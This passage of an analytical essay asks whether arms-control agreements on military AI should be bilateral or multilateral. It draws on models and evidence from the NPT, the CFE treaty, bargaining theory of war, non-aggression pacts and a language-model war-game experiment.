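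The model also assumes that each state's compliance cost doesn't depend on what the others do, which is doubtful for weapons. If the fourth and fifth states are rivals, each might give up only 1 by joining, as long as the other joined too. The five costs would then be 1, 1, 2, 1 and 1. A uniform treaty would require 10 in inducements and tailored deals 6, so bilateral deals would save 4 instead of 29. Getting rivals to sign together can therefore reduce the inducements needed by more than tailoring an offer to each state.

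Thompson and Verdier use the two sources of waste to predict which kind of agreement states will choose. The member surplus is large when compliance costs vary widely among states and one state's conduct strongly affects others. If either condition is missing, the surplus is small.

| | Small member surplus | Large member surplus |
|---|---|---|
| **Low transaction costs** | No clear prediction | Bilateral deals (foreign investment) |
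| **High transaction costs** | One multilateral treaty (human rights) | A mixture, with the most states left out (trade, climate) |

More than 2,700 bilateral treaties cover foreign investment. They are easy to negotiate because most follow a standard model, and easy to monitor because the investor notices a violation at once. Human rights agreements are mostly multilateral because one government's treatment of its own citizens has limited effects abroad.

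These cases illustrate the theory more than they test it, because Thompson and Verdier chose them and judged the size of the costs themselves. Trade also fits the theory only in part. The theory predicts that many states will stay outside the regime, but more than three quarters had joined by the mid-1990s.

Limits on autonomous weapons probably belong with trade and climate agreements, because some armies would give up far more than others and all would be hard to monitor. A rule that people must control nuclear launches is closer to human rights agreements, because most states would give up little by accepting it. A single text might be enough for those states.

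### The non-proliferation treaty as a mixed agreement

Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, applies similar reasoning to the NPT. The founders, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, wanted other states to give up the right to build nuclear weapons. The model pairs these other states as local rivals. If only one of a pair arms, it gains z and its rival loses z, and building the weapons costs c. The founders can reward a state for joining, impose a penalty d on one that refuses, and impose another on a member they catch cheating.

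A state joins if the reward is at least z − c − d. With z = 5, c = 1 and d = 2, the founders have to offer 2, because a state whose rival has joined gets 5 − 1 − 2 = 2 by refusing and arming.

It might still join and cheat. To deter this, the penalty for cheating has to be at least d + (z − c)q/(1 − q), where q is the chance that the founders miss the violation. The minimum penalty is 3 when inspectors miss a fifth of violations and 38 when they miss nine tenths. For secret software, the share missed is probably closer to nine tenths. A generous offer could therefore bring many members into an AI agreement who would gain by cheating.

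According to Verdier, states fell into three groups. One group joined on the treaty's own terms, which included access to civilian nuclear technology. It included Mexico, Peru, Senegal and Morocco, as well as Sweden, which had been able to build a bomb.

Other states needed bilateral threats or incentives. In the 1970s South Korea planned to buy a French plant that could separate plutonium for a weapon. The United States threatened to stop supplying a reactor under construction and promised to keep its troops in the country, and the purchase fell through. After the Soviet Union broke up, American mediation and money helped bring Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine into the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

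The founders could not or would not give a third group of states what they wanted in return for joining. India, Israel and Pakistan have never joined, and Brazil, Argentina and several others stayed out for decades.

Verdier also examined when 157 countries ratified the treaty. Countries with a long-running rivalry ratified at a rate 41% lower than similar countries without one. A superpower's promise of defence raised the rate by 71%. The number of states that had already ratified made no noticeable difference, which is some evidence against the idea that a growing membership leads other states to join.

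### How well the nuclear case holds up

Defence guarantees did not have the same effect everywhere. Their effect became clear only after Verdier separated out the Rio Pact, which commits the United States to defend much of Latin America. The pact's members were slower to ratify than other countries, and Verdier has no ready explanation. They had signed a regional treaty against nuclear weapons in 1967, so some may have seen less need for a global one.

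Most of the guarantees also came before the NPT. Verdier counts NATO as a set of bilateral guarantees on the grounds that only the United States was indispensable to it. But the United States had promised to defend Western Europe in 1949, nineteen years before the NPT opened for signature, so that promise was hardly made in return for joining the treaty. The statistics therefore show that protected states were readier to give up nuclear weapons, but not that the treaty's founders secured their membership through separate bargains, for which South Korea is better evidence.

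India is a harder problem for the theory. It wanted the nuclear powers to disarm, and no private deal with India could deliver that. Verdier treats this as an unusually large demand. Other scholars see it as a protest against a treaty that let five states keep their weapons, which many developing countries resent. If those scholars are right, private inducements could deepen the grievance they are meant to settle. India also did well outside the treaty. In 2008 the main nuclear suppliers, at American urging, exempted it from their ban on most nuclear trade with states that refuse full inspections. An exception like this makes it harder to persuade the next holdout that staying out will hurt it.

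Verdier's model also assumes that the founders act as one. In practice they depended on other exporters of nuclear technology, and between 1977 and 1991 those exporters were divided. France, Germany and others were willing to build sensitive plants that the United States, Canada and Australia wanted to restrict. In that period, states ratified at half the rate of the years before and after. The end of the Cold War could explain much of the recovery, and Verdier had to drop it from the analysis to estimate the effect of the split. But states plausibly had less reason to join when they could buy the same technology without joining.

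### How institutions change with the number of parties

Both models leave open how states should run an agreement once they have joined it. *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, the opening article of a 2001 project by the political scientists Barbara Koremenos, Charles Lipson and Duncan Snidal, offers conjectures about this. As the number of states grows, they expect more centralisation, because working through a shared body takes less effort than separate exchanges between each pair of states. They expect each state to have less control, because a large group in which everyone has a veto tends to deadlock. They also expect less flexibility, because renegotiating takes longer and gives more states a chance to hold out for better terms.

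Another of their conjectures favours small agreements. When the temptation to cheat is strong, they expect states to restrict membership.

*Rational Design* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, 2001) counts only five findings on the conjectures about numbers across the project's eight case studies, and four supported the conjectures. The exception was civil aviation, where states kept their vetoes as the group grew because air transport mattered to their security and prestige. Military AI affects security even more directly, and the CCW's parties have kept their vetoes too.

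All three studies that examined restricted membership went against the conjecture. Koremenos and colleagues explain one of these results with the example of German factories that pollute a river upstream of the Netherlands. An agreement without Germany would be easier to enforce but would not help the Dutch.

Later studies used much larger samples. *When, What, and Why do States Choose to Delegate?* (Koremenos, 2008) examines treaties registered with the United Nations and finds that almost half delegate some task, most often settling disputes. States are more likely to give the task to an outside body, such as an international court, when the parties are more numerous and more varied, which supports the conjecture on centralisation. Delegation also varies with the subject of the agreement. *(Re)discovering the continent*, a chapter from Koremenos's later book, reports that 63% of disarmament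 agreements give an international organisation a formal part in monitoring, compared with less than a quarter of other security agreements.

The best evidence on dispute settlement comes from trade agreements. *Why Do Some International Institutions Contain Strong Dispute Settlement Provisions?* (Allee and Elsig, 2014) compares nearly 600 of them. Agreements with more members have stronger procedures for enforcing the rules, as do agreements that require more of their members. Those that include the United States also tend to have stronger procedures.

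The evidence on flexibility is thin. One of the eight case studies supported the conjecture. The 2001 article also notes that commodity agreements among about forty countries are renegotiated much less often than monetary agreements among the seven largest advanced economies. It predicts that the number of parties will have little effect on withdrawal clauses.

States usually choose an agreement's members and institutions together, so these correlations don't show that admitting fifty more states to an AI agreement would give it a stronger inspectorate or court. They do suggest that most large agreements without such bodies, like the existing texts on military AI, require little of their members.

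### Three ways to mix

In an **expanding core**, a few states that control something outsiders want settle the rules first, then admit others who meet their terms of entry. The GATT began with 23 countries and offered newcomers access to their markets. The Nuclear Suppliers Group began in 1975 with seven exporters, and 38 more countries had joined by 2008. The nuclear suppliers' quarrels illustrate the risk that outsiders will lose their reason to join if one member sells them the benefit anyway.

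Under a **framework with optional protocols**, states first agree on general aims, definitions and a secretariat, and those willing to go further later accept specific duties. The climate convention of 1992 worked this way. Only 38 countries took on binding limits under its Kyoto Protocol of 1997, and the limits differed by country. Japan, Canada and Russia held out until the European Union let them count more of the carbon their forests absorb, and then ratified. But the United States never ratified, China had no limit to meet, and the protocol took eight years to enter into force.

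A framework for military AI could begin with shared definitions and a channel for reporting accidents, then add one protocol on nuclear command and another on drones. The CCW already has this structure, but its consensus rule lets any one party block a new protocol, so a new framework would need to let willing states adopt protocols among themselves.

When states negotiate as two blocs, the allies in each bloc agree on a position, the blocs negotiate a total for each side, and each bloc divides its total among its members. This can make a negotiation among dozens of states almost bilateral. The arrangement depends on the blocs lasting as long as the agreement.

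### What happened when a bloc dissolved

The 16 members of NATO and the six remaining members of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe in November 1990. It allowed each side 20,000 tanks between the Atlantic and the Urals, and set equal limits on armoured vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. No single state could have more than about two thirds of its side's limit.

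The Warsaw Pact dissolved in July 1991 and the Soviet Union that December, before the treaty had entered into force. Eight Soviet successor states rescued it in May 1992 by dividing the Soviet allowance of 13,150 tanks, of which Russia got 6,400 and Ukraine 4,080. By the end of 1995 the parties had eliminated more than 50,000 weapons.

The limits were still based on two blocs, however. By 2004 all of the Soviet Union's former allies in the treaty had joined NATO, and their original allowance of 6,850 tanks had in effect passed to NATO. The treaty allowed NATO members up to 26,850 tanks in Europe and Russia 6,400. Most NATO armies were well below their limits, but the treaty no longer guaranteed the balance it was written to create.

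In 1999 the parties signed an adapted version that replaced the bloc totals with limits for each state and territory. NATO's members refused to ratify it until Russia had withdrawn its troops from Georgia and Moldova. Russia suspended the original treaty in 2007 and left it in November 2023, and NATO's members then suspended it.

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe set limits by bloc, so a country that changed alliances also changed the military balance under the treaty. Correcting this required every party to ratify a new text. The bloc limits did not cause the disputes over Georgia and Moldova, however, and the treaty outlasted the Warsaw Pact by sixteen years before Russia suspended it. An agreement on AI could reduce the danger from changing alliances by giving each state its own limit from the start, or by automatically lowering a bloc's total for each member it gained.

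It is also unclear who would be in the second bloc. China's only formal ally is North Korea, and Russia would probably not let Beijing negotiate on its behalf.

### Where an AI agreement could start

Negotiators of nuclear agreements often had to work bilaterally and multilaterally at the same time. *Multilateralism and Bilateralism in Controlling Nuclear Weapons*, CISAC's summary of a 2023 workshop that the Stanford research centre co-hosted, lists the role of bilateral relationships in multilateral talks among the lessons of that history. Proposals for AI differ mainly in which group they would start with. The most detailed proposals cover frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) and would limit armed forces only indirectly.

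Plan A, described earlier, begins with the United States and China. So does a draft agreement that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, published in 2025. Under the draft, the two countries would lead a coalition that limits the size of training runs, tracks AI chips and bans research that leads towards superintelligence.

Other proposals start with a larger group of countries. In *Chips for Peace* (2024), the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe suggests that the United States and its allies regulate their own frontier developers and share the benefits of safe AI with other countries. They would also use their control of the chip supply to stop outsiders from undercutting the rules. Alex Amadori and colleagues proposed in 2025 that middle powers start an agreement without either superpower and use trade restrictions to press both to stop developing superintelligence.

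| Who would start | Example | What it covers | What would draw others in |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China | The 2025 draft agreement | Frontier AI | Access to AI chips |
| United States and allies | *Chips for Peace* | Frontier AI | Shared benefits; access to AI chips |
| Middle powers | Amadori and colleagues | Superintelligence | Pressure through trade |
| United States and China | The Shenzhen understanding of 2026 | Military decisions that use AI | Nothing announced |
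| Seven states in the CCW | Their October 2026 proposal | Autonomous weapons | Mainly the appeal of a common rule |

An agreement that starts with the United States and China is easier to negotiate than one with many parties, and it covers the countries with the most computing power. But neither country can simply pay the other to join. Each would give up a lot by complying and sees the other as its main rival, so each first has to accept limits in return for limits on the other. Only after that could the two act together towards other countries, as the United States and the Soviet Union did over the NPT.

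Middle powers have the opposite problem. They can agree on a text quickly because most of them would give up little. In the five-state example, they are the states with compliance costs of 1 to 3, and none of them can easily give the fifth state what the separate deal requires. They could instead put pressure on it, since the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea all make things the AI industry needs. But doing so would also hurt the state that applies the pressure, so each would be tempted to leave it to the others.

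The case for starting with more than two parties is strongest for autonomous drones, because an agreement between the United States and China would leave out many of the countries that build them. For frontier AI, and probably for nuclear command, it looks better to start with the two leading powers and add the chip-making countries soon afterwards.

Most of the inducements on offer concern technology. Security would matter more to states that expect to fight. Poland might want air defences that can stop drone swarms before it gave up its own swarms, while a Gulf state might settle for computing power. Giving a state access to chips in a data centre abroad is safer than shipping it the chips, because the founders can cut off access after a violation.

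The founders would also have to decide how openly to make such offers. Thompson and Verdier point out that separate deals let a founder avoid justifying each payment in public. If a single text sets out each state's terms, weaker states can bargain as a group and better resist pressure. Secret payments would be hard to defend in an agreement that depends on transparency, so the founders have good reason to publish at least who receives what.

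### Whether allies and rising powers would follow

The main objection to starting with two great powers is that others may not follow them. Even during the Cold War, the superpowers only partly succeeded in getting other states to follow. France and China stayed out of the NPT until 1992, and South Korea and Taiwan explored nuclear weapons while relying on American protection.

Bilateral restraint can make compliance harder for an ally. If the United States gave up autonomous drones that it had planned to use in defence of Taiwan, Taiwan would have more reason to build its own, and so might Japan. American negotiators would have to offer those allies something in return, and China might see a new guarantee to Taiwan as a reason to reject the original deal.

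Guarantees also have to last as long as the restraint they are meant to secure. Verdier argues that North Korea, Iraq and Iran sped up their nuclear programmes as Soviet protection weakened and then ended. Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons on its territory in return for a 1994 promise by Russia, the United States and Britain to respect its borders. Russia broke that promise in 2014 and again in 2022. Any government asked to give up a useful weapon in return for a promise now has that example to consider.

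Rising powers have a different complaint. India objected to the NPT because it permanently divided states into those that could have nuclear weapons and those that could not. A limit on AI need not divide states this way. If every party accepted the same cap on the size of training runs, India could still build up to the cap while the United States and China waited. But those two countries would keep the models they already had, and India could reasonably ask for access to them as a condition of joining.

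## Whether treaties restrain conflict less among many states than between two

Governments limit weapons partly to make war less likely. If treaties restrained conflict less among many states than between two, that would be a reason to prefer bilateral agreements on military AI. But it is easy to confuse the claim that treaties do less to reduce conflict among many states with the claim that conflict is more likely among them.

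Suppose that war breaks out in 10% of disputes between two states and 30% of disputes among three, and that a treaty lowers these figures to 5% and 18%. War is more likely among three states with or without the treaty. The treaty prevents half of the wars between two states but only 40% of those among three, so in that sense it works less well among three. But it prevents more wars for every 100 disputes among three states (12) than between two (5).

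A larger group also contains more pairs of states that could fight. Ten states form 45 pairs. If each pair independently had a 1% chance of war each year, the group would have a 36% chance of at least one war that year, even though each pair would be no more likely to fight than if there were only two states.

Limits on weapons seldom forbid war. The INF Treaty banned a class of missiles and New START capped warheads, but neither prohibited an attack. Such limits can still make war less likely, for example by removing weapons that reward a surprise attack. States can also keep a limit during a war, as Britain and Germany did in the Second World War by not using poison gas against each other. Morrow's finding that joint ratification strengthened reciprocity likewise concerns states' conduct during war rather than their decision to go to war.

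### Why three states may find no settlement

According to the standard bargaining theory of war, two states can always find a settlement that both prefer to fighting, because it spares them the losses of war, provided they know each other's strength and can trust the settlement to last. *More dangerous than dyads* (Gallop, 2016) shows that when a third state is involved, such a settlement may not exist even under these conditions.

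In Gallop's model, states disagree about a single policy, such as how freely foreign drones may patrol a disputed strait. Each state's payoff is 1 minus the distance between the outcome and its preferred policy, minus its war costs if it fights. Its chance of winning a war is its share of the total strength of the states fighting, and the winner imposes its preferred policy. The states first consider the settlement that gives peace the best chance. If all accept, it is certain to hold. If one attacks another, a third state can join the war or stay out.

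Suppose that A prefers a policy of 0 and C a policy of 1, they are equally strong, and war would reduce each one's payoff by 0.05. If no other state is involved, each expects a payoff of 0.45 from war. A therefore accepts any policy up to 0.55 and C accepts any policy from 0.45 up, so they can settle anywhere between the two.

Suppose there is also a third state, B, which is just as strong, has the same war costs and prefers 0.5. A would rather attack B than C, because a defeat by B would only move the policy to 0.5. If C stayed out, A would expect 0.70 from this war and would reject any policy above 0.30. By the same reasoning, C would reject any policy below 0.70, so no settlement would satisfy both.

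But C would join a war between A and B, because it would expect 0.45 by joining and only 0.25 by staying out. A three-way war would give A only 0.45, less than the 0.50 it gets from a settlement at 0.5. C has the same reason not to attack, so peace holds. Gallop sees this kind of deterrence in the Taiwan Strait, where China tolerates policies it might otherwise fight over because it expects the United States to intervene.

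The threat that a third state will join a war does not always prevent one. In one of Gallop's cases, B prefers a policy of 0.1 and is three times as strong as each of the others. War would reduce A's and C's payoffs by 0.1 each and B's by 0.5. If C attacks A, B stays out because joining would reduce its payoff too much, so C insists on a policy of at least 0.40. If A attacks B, C joins, but B has a 60% chance of winning and wants almost the same policy as A. The average outcome of that war is 0.26, so A rejects anything above 0.36. No policy satisfies both A and C, so the states go to war even though they know everything about one another and any settlement would be perfectly enforced.

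| Situation | Highest policy A accepts | Lowest policy C accepts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C alone | 0.55 | 0.45 | Peace |
| B at 0.5, if outsiders never join a war | 0.30 | 0.70 | War |
| B at 0.5, if outsiders can join | 0.55 | 0.45 | Peace |
| Gallop's case with a strong B at 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.40 | War |
| The same case, if B must join any war | 0.36 | 0.225 | Peace |

The war in Gallop's case depends on A attacking B, the state whose views are closest to its own, because A has no other way to bring B's strength into the fight. This is odd, since a real government would ask B for help first. Gallop also examines a version in which two states can fight as allies, and finds that war remains possible unless fighting together gives them a large extra advantage.

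The last row of the table adds a treaty to Gallop's case, obliging B to join any war between A and C. C then has much less to gain by attacking A, and all three states can accept a policy between 0.225 and 0.36. Two states in this model would have kept the peace without a treaty, so a treaty between them could not have prevented any wars. The model therefore supports the claim that conflict is more likely among three states, but gives no reason to think that treaties restrain it less among three than between two. But B would get 0.50 by breaking its promise after an attack and only 0.30 by keeping it, so the others might not believe the promise.

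Gallop also notes that better information can make some of these disputes worse. In the case with a strong B, if A wrongly believed that C was 30% stronger than it was, A would accept a policy of 0.40 and avoid war. Inspections that corrected the mistake would remove the only chance of a settlement. This case is unusual, but it is a reason not to assume that more transparency about military AI always makes war less likely.

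Gallop simulated 6,888,000 combinations of preferences, strength and war costs, and 75,051 of them (about 1.1%) ended in war. War was more common when the states wanted very different policies and less common when their strength was unequal. The 1.1% depends on which combinations Gallop included, so it is not an estimate of how often real disputes among three states lead to war.

### Dividing a good instead of setting a policy

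The result changes if the states are dividing something, such as territory or fishing rights. Gallop finds that three fully informed states can then always agree on a division that all of them prefer to war.

Suppose three equally strong states are dividing a territory worth 1. If they go to war, the winner takes everything, and each state that fights loses 0.05 whatever the outcome. A state left out of the war would get nothing, so it joins for a one-third chance of winning. A three-way war is worth about 0.28 to each state, while an equal division is worth 0.33.

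The states also have more flexibility when they divide a good than when they choose a single policy, because they can give each state a different amount. With a single policy, any move towards C's preference is a move away from A's. Between two states the extra flexibility makes no difference, since whatever one gains the other loses in either case.

Gallop's result fits Gilligan's argument for letting terms differ by state. A large group may find it easier to agree on a separate drone limit for each state than on a single definition of human control. But one state's drones threaten its neighbours, so limiting them differs somewhat from dividing territory.

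### What the record of disputes shows

Real disputes seem to fit the idea that more states mean more danger. Gallop reports that militarised disputes with more than two states became wars with a probability of 0.15, compared with 0.02 for disputes between two. For disputes with exactly three states, the probability was about 0.1.

States may join disputes that are already becoming wars, so these figures do not show that additional states cause wars. Suppose 1,000 disputes begin between two states, and 46 become wars for reasons unrelated to any other state. Other states then join 30 of the 46 wars and 170 of the other 954 disputes. Wars now make up 15% of the 200 disputes involving more than two states and 2% of the 800 involving only two. These percentages match Gallop's, although the additional states caused none of the wars.

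Alliances make this explanation plausible. Peace Science Digest's *Are Alliances a Prerequisite for Multiparty War?* summarises research by John Vasquez and Ashlea Rundlett, who found that 95% of the participants in the First World War and all of those in the Second had earlier alliances. An alliance can draw a state into a war that two others started. It can also make the first two more willing to fight, so some of the difference in Gallop's figures may still be causal. To find out how much, researchers would have to count the states involved at the start of each dispute, before the fighting drew in others.

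### Two great powers or several

A related debate concerns how the number of great powers affects conflict. In 1979 Kenneth Waltz argued that a world with two great powers is more stable, because each knows whom to watch and neither depends much on its allies. John Mearsheimer added in 2001 that several great powers form more pairs that could fight and are more likely to misjudge one another. Karl Deutsch and J. David Singer, however, had argued in 1964 that more powers could make conflict less likely by dividing their attention. If six powers watched one another equally, each would give each rival only a fifth of its attention, which might be too little to sustain an arms race.

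There is little historical evidence to settle whether treaties restrain conflict less among many states than between two. The Cold War is the main modern example of a world with two great powers, and it coincided with the arrival of nuclear weapons, which gave both sides another reason to avoid war.

Jackson and Nei (2014), in *Networks of Military Alliances, Wars, and International Trade*, give a formal reason why larger numbers of states could be unstable. In their model, allied countries attack another country whenever their combined strength is enough to defeat it and any of its allies that do not join the attack. Maintaining an alliance takes resources, so a country keeps one only if it would be vulnerable without it.

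In this model, two equally strong countries are safe from each other because neither can defeat the other. With three equally strong countries, any two can ally and defeat the third. An alliance of all three does not help, because two of them can still turn on the third. All three would be safe only if defenders had a large enough advantage to hold off attackers with twice their strength.

Jackson and Nei show more generally that no network of purely military alliances is stable. Stable networks become possible once allies also trade. Trade gives countries an economic reason to keep more alliances, and those alliances protect them. Countries also lose trade if they attack a partner.

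Jackson and Nei report that wars per pair of countries fell from 0.00056 a year in 1820–1959 to 0.00005 in 1960–2000. The number of countries grew greatly over that time, so more states need not mean a higher rate of war. Part of the fall may reflect the many new pairs of distant countries with little reason to fight, but the rate per country also fell by more than two thirds. In explaining the decline, they emphasise trade, though they think nuclear weapons contributed too.

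The number of great powers is also different from the number of parties to a treaty. The NPT gained more than a hundred parties during the Cold War, when there were only two superpowers. So even if Waltz was right, it would not follow that a treaty with two parties restrains its members more than one with a hundred.

### An experiment with language models

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) makes the most direct experimental comparison between two and three players. The players were copies of the language models GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini (OpenAI), Sonnet (Anthropic) and Gemini (Google). In each period, every player chose to attack or do nothing, and the game ended as soon as anyone attacked. The outcomes ranked as in the prisoner's dilemma, with attacking in place of arming. A game could last up to ten periods, but in most conditions the players did not know the limit.

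Each condition had 80 games, 20 for each of the four models. In one condition, two players could send nonbinding public messages. The table shows how many games ended in war.

| Model | Two players | Three players | Two players with messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 90% |
| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 30% |
| Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| All four | 65% | 81.3% | 42.5% |

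Wars should be somewhat more common with three players, because one attack is enough to start a war and there are more players who could attack. If each player had been as likely to attack as in the two-player games, independently of the others, about 71% of the three-player games would have ended in war. The actual rate was about ten points higher, and most of that excess came from Sonnet, which never attacked in the two-player games without messages. The share of players that attacked also rose, from 49% to 62%. The third player therefore seems to have made the models more likely to attack, as well as adding another possible attacker.

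The explanations the models wrote before choosing fit this. The share that mentioned protecting themselves or striking first rose from 28% with two players to 34% with three. Chupilkin cautions that such text does not directly show how a model decides.

The experiment did not test whether treaties restrain conflict less when there are more players. It had no binding treaties, and Chupilkin let players send messages only in the two-player game, where messages reduced wars by 22.5 percentage points. Messages might have helped more among three players, because there was more fear to overcome, or they might have helped less, because each player had to trust two others.

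Even the result that three players fight more than two is only weak evidence about states. Results varied greatly between models, and 51 of the 52 wars between two players without messages began in the first period, before the players had any experience of each other, as rival governments do. An attack also ended the game, whereas governments can respond to one. Chupilkin presents the experiment as a way to explore theories, not to predict what states would do.

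### Whether promises not to attack keep the peace

Non-aggression pacts, in which states promise not to use force against each other, are the treaties most directly about war. They are a weaker guide to limits on military AI, because those limits restrict how a state arms or fights. Research is divided on whether these pacts restrain conflict.

Michaela Mattes and Greg Vonnahme found in 2010 that states with nonaggression pacts were less likely to fight each other, although the effect weakened over time. They attribute the reduction in conflict to the damage that breaking a public promise does to a government's reputation.

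Long, Nordstrom and Baek (2007), in *Allying for Peace*, found a similar result for pairs of allied states from 1816 to 2001. They counted three kinds of promise: not to use force against an ally, not to help its enemies and not to interfere in its domestic affairs. With each additional promise, the risk of armed conflict between the two allies at any given time was 37% lower, and with all three it was 75% lower. But the risk was more than three times as high when the alliance created a commission to settle disputes. This is probably because states create commissions when they already expect trouble, so the other results may not be purely causal either.

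Lupu and Poast (2016), in *Team of former rivals*, argue that states sign pacts after a rivalry has ended, to convince outsiders that it is over. They compared 137 groups of states that formed pacts with a sample of 10,531 groups that did not, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Why Do Former Rivals Form Non-Aggression Pacts?* In groups that formed a pact, an average of 3.7% of pairs of states had ended a rivalry in the previous ten years, compared with 0.7% in the other groups.

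If Lupu and Poast are right, peace after a pact may come mostly from the end of the rivalry. A pact could still help by bringing in trade and investment from countries that had feared another war. Williams (2025) tested this in *Aid for Non-aggression* with aid data from 1991 to 2014. Outsiders traded and invested more with countries that had promised not to attack each other, but only when one also gave the other enough aid. A promise that requires no sacrifice may therefore persuade few people, which is a problem for the existing declarations on military AI too.

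The studies also define pacts differently. Only 29 of the 137 agreements that Lupu and Poast used are called non-aggression pacts. The others include at least 15 peace treaties or ceasefires and many friendship treaties, such as one between Belarus and Kazakhstan. Many states that signed friendship treaties were not rivals, so counting their treaties could make promises not to attack look more effective than they are.

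Looking only at agreements called non-aggression pacts creates the opposite problem. States signed 22 of the 29 between 1925 and 1941, and many of the signatories were in danger of war. The Soviet Union signed twelve and Nazi Germany signed six, often to reassure neighbours or keep opponents divided while they armed. These pacts could look ineffective even if they delayed some wars.

Poland had bilateral pacts with both Germany and the Soviet Union. Germany renounced its pact in April 1939 and invaded Poland that September, and the Soviet Union invaded 16 days later. All three countries had also joined the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928, in which dozens of states renounced war as an instrument of policy. Neither the bilateral pacts nor the multilateral one prevented the invasions, so this case does not show that either kind restrains conflict better.

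### Bilateral and multilateral promises compared

Researchers do not appear to have directly compared how well bilateral and multilateral non-aggression pacts prevent war. One obstacle is the small number of multilateral pacts. Lupu and Poast's data contain only 14, compared with 123 bilateral ones.

Researchers usually split a multilateral treaty into pairs of states, so a treaty with 20 members is analyzed as if it were 190 separate treaties. Long and colleagues use this approach and do not account for the number of members, so their results cannot show whether a promise works better in a small treaty. Large treaties can also dominate the results. If all 14 multilateral pacts in Lupu and Poast's data had ten members, they would supply 630 pairs, about five times as many as the 123 bilateral pacts, and an average across pairs would mostly reflect those 14 pacts.

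Hwang and Park (2024), in *Maritime Claims and Conflict Management in Multilateral Alliances*, come closer to a comparison. They studied pairs of states with competing maritime claims in Europe and the Americas from 1900 to 2001. Members of multilateral alliances made more attempts to settle their claims peacefully. Hwang and Park suggest that other members can mediate or offer something in exchange for a settlement, as NATO tried to do when Britain and Iceland clashed over fishing. A large group may also be slower to retaliate, so a mistake does less damage.

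Hwang and Park's data hardly allow a comparison between multilateral and bilateral alliances. Each observation covers a dispute between two states in one year, and only 41 of the 3,197 observations involve states that have only a bilateral alliance, so the study mostly compares multilateral allies with states that have no alliance. It also measures attempts at settlement, not wars. It provides some evidence that large groups can help their members manage disputes, but it does not show that they do so better than bilateral treaties.

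Multilateral alliances can also worsen disputes between their members. Ronald Krebs argued in 1999 that an alliance's protection against outside threats leaves its members freer to pursue quarrels with each other, as Greece and Turkey did inside NATO. A bilateral alliance could have the same effect, so this argument, too, leaves open whether treaties restrain conflict less among many states than between two.

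*International reputation and alliance portfolios* presents evidence that states tend to put unreliable allies in multilateral alliances, which spread the risk, rather than bilateral ones. A simple comparison of the two types could therefore make multilateral promises look weaker because less reliable states made them.

### A study that could test the claim

A better historical study would start with groups of states in a dispute, before any of them had signed a pact. Fordham and Poast (2016) argue that leaders judge a possible alliance as a whole, not one partner at a time, so researchers should study groups instead of pairs. Researchers would record the number of states in each group, then compare similar groups with and without a pact by counting how many had fighting in the next ten years.

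Researchers would also need to separate the number of states in a dispute from the number of parties to a treaty. Three states can promise not to attack one another in one joint pact or in three bilateral pacts. Both arrangements cover the same three pairs of states, so any difference in how well they worked would come from the design of the treaties, not the number of states.

History probably does not provide enough cases to show whether treaties restrain conflict less among many states than between two. Suppose that pacts reduced the ten-year risk of war from 10% to 5% between two states, but only from 10% to 7.5% in larger groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 3,700 pairs and 3,700 larger groups with a pact, and as many of each without one. Even a much larger difference would be hard to detect with 14 multilateral pacts.

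Researchers could get more cases from an experiment that randomly assigns people to groups of two or three, with or without a treaty, and has them play a game like Chupilkin's. Suppose war was as common as in Chupilkin's experiment, and a treaty reduced it by 22.5 percentage points between two players and by half as much among three. Detecting the difference between those two effects would take about 520 games in each of the four conditions, or 5,200 people if nobody played twice. Language models could play the same number of games much more cheaply, but their choices would be weaker evidence of how governments behave.

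An experiment should first test the treaty with an automatic penalty for attacking. In a second round, the other players could decide whether to pay to impose the penalty. If the treaty worked equally well in groups of two and three with the automatic penalty, but worse in groups of three when players had to impose it, the problem would be second-order free-riding, in which players leave others to pay for punishment. Negotiators could then concentrate on who punishes violations instead of trying to keep the number of parties small.

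To apply the results to military AI, researchers would also need to test a treaty that bans a weapon but not an attack. Players might choose whether to field an autonomous weapon that improves their chances in a war but sometimes starts one by accident. The experiment could then measure separately how often players broke the ban and how often they went to war. A treaty might keep the weapon out of use in both pairs and larger groups but prevent wars only in pairs, or the other way round.
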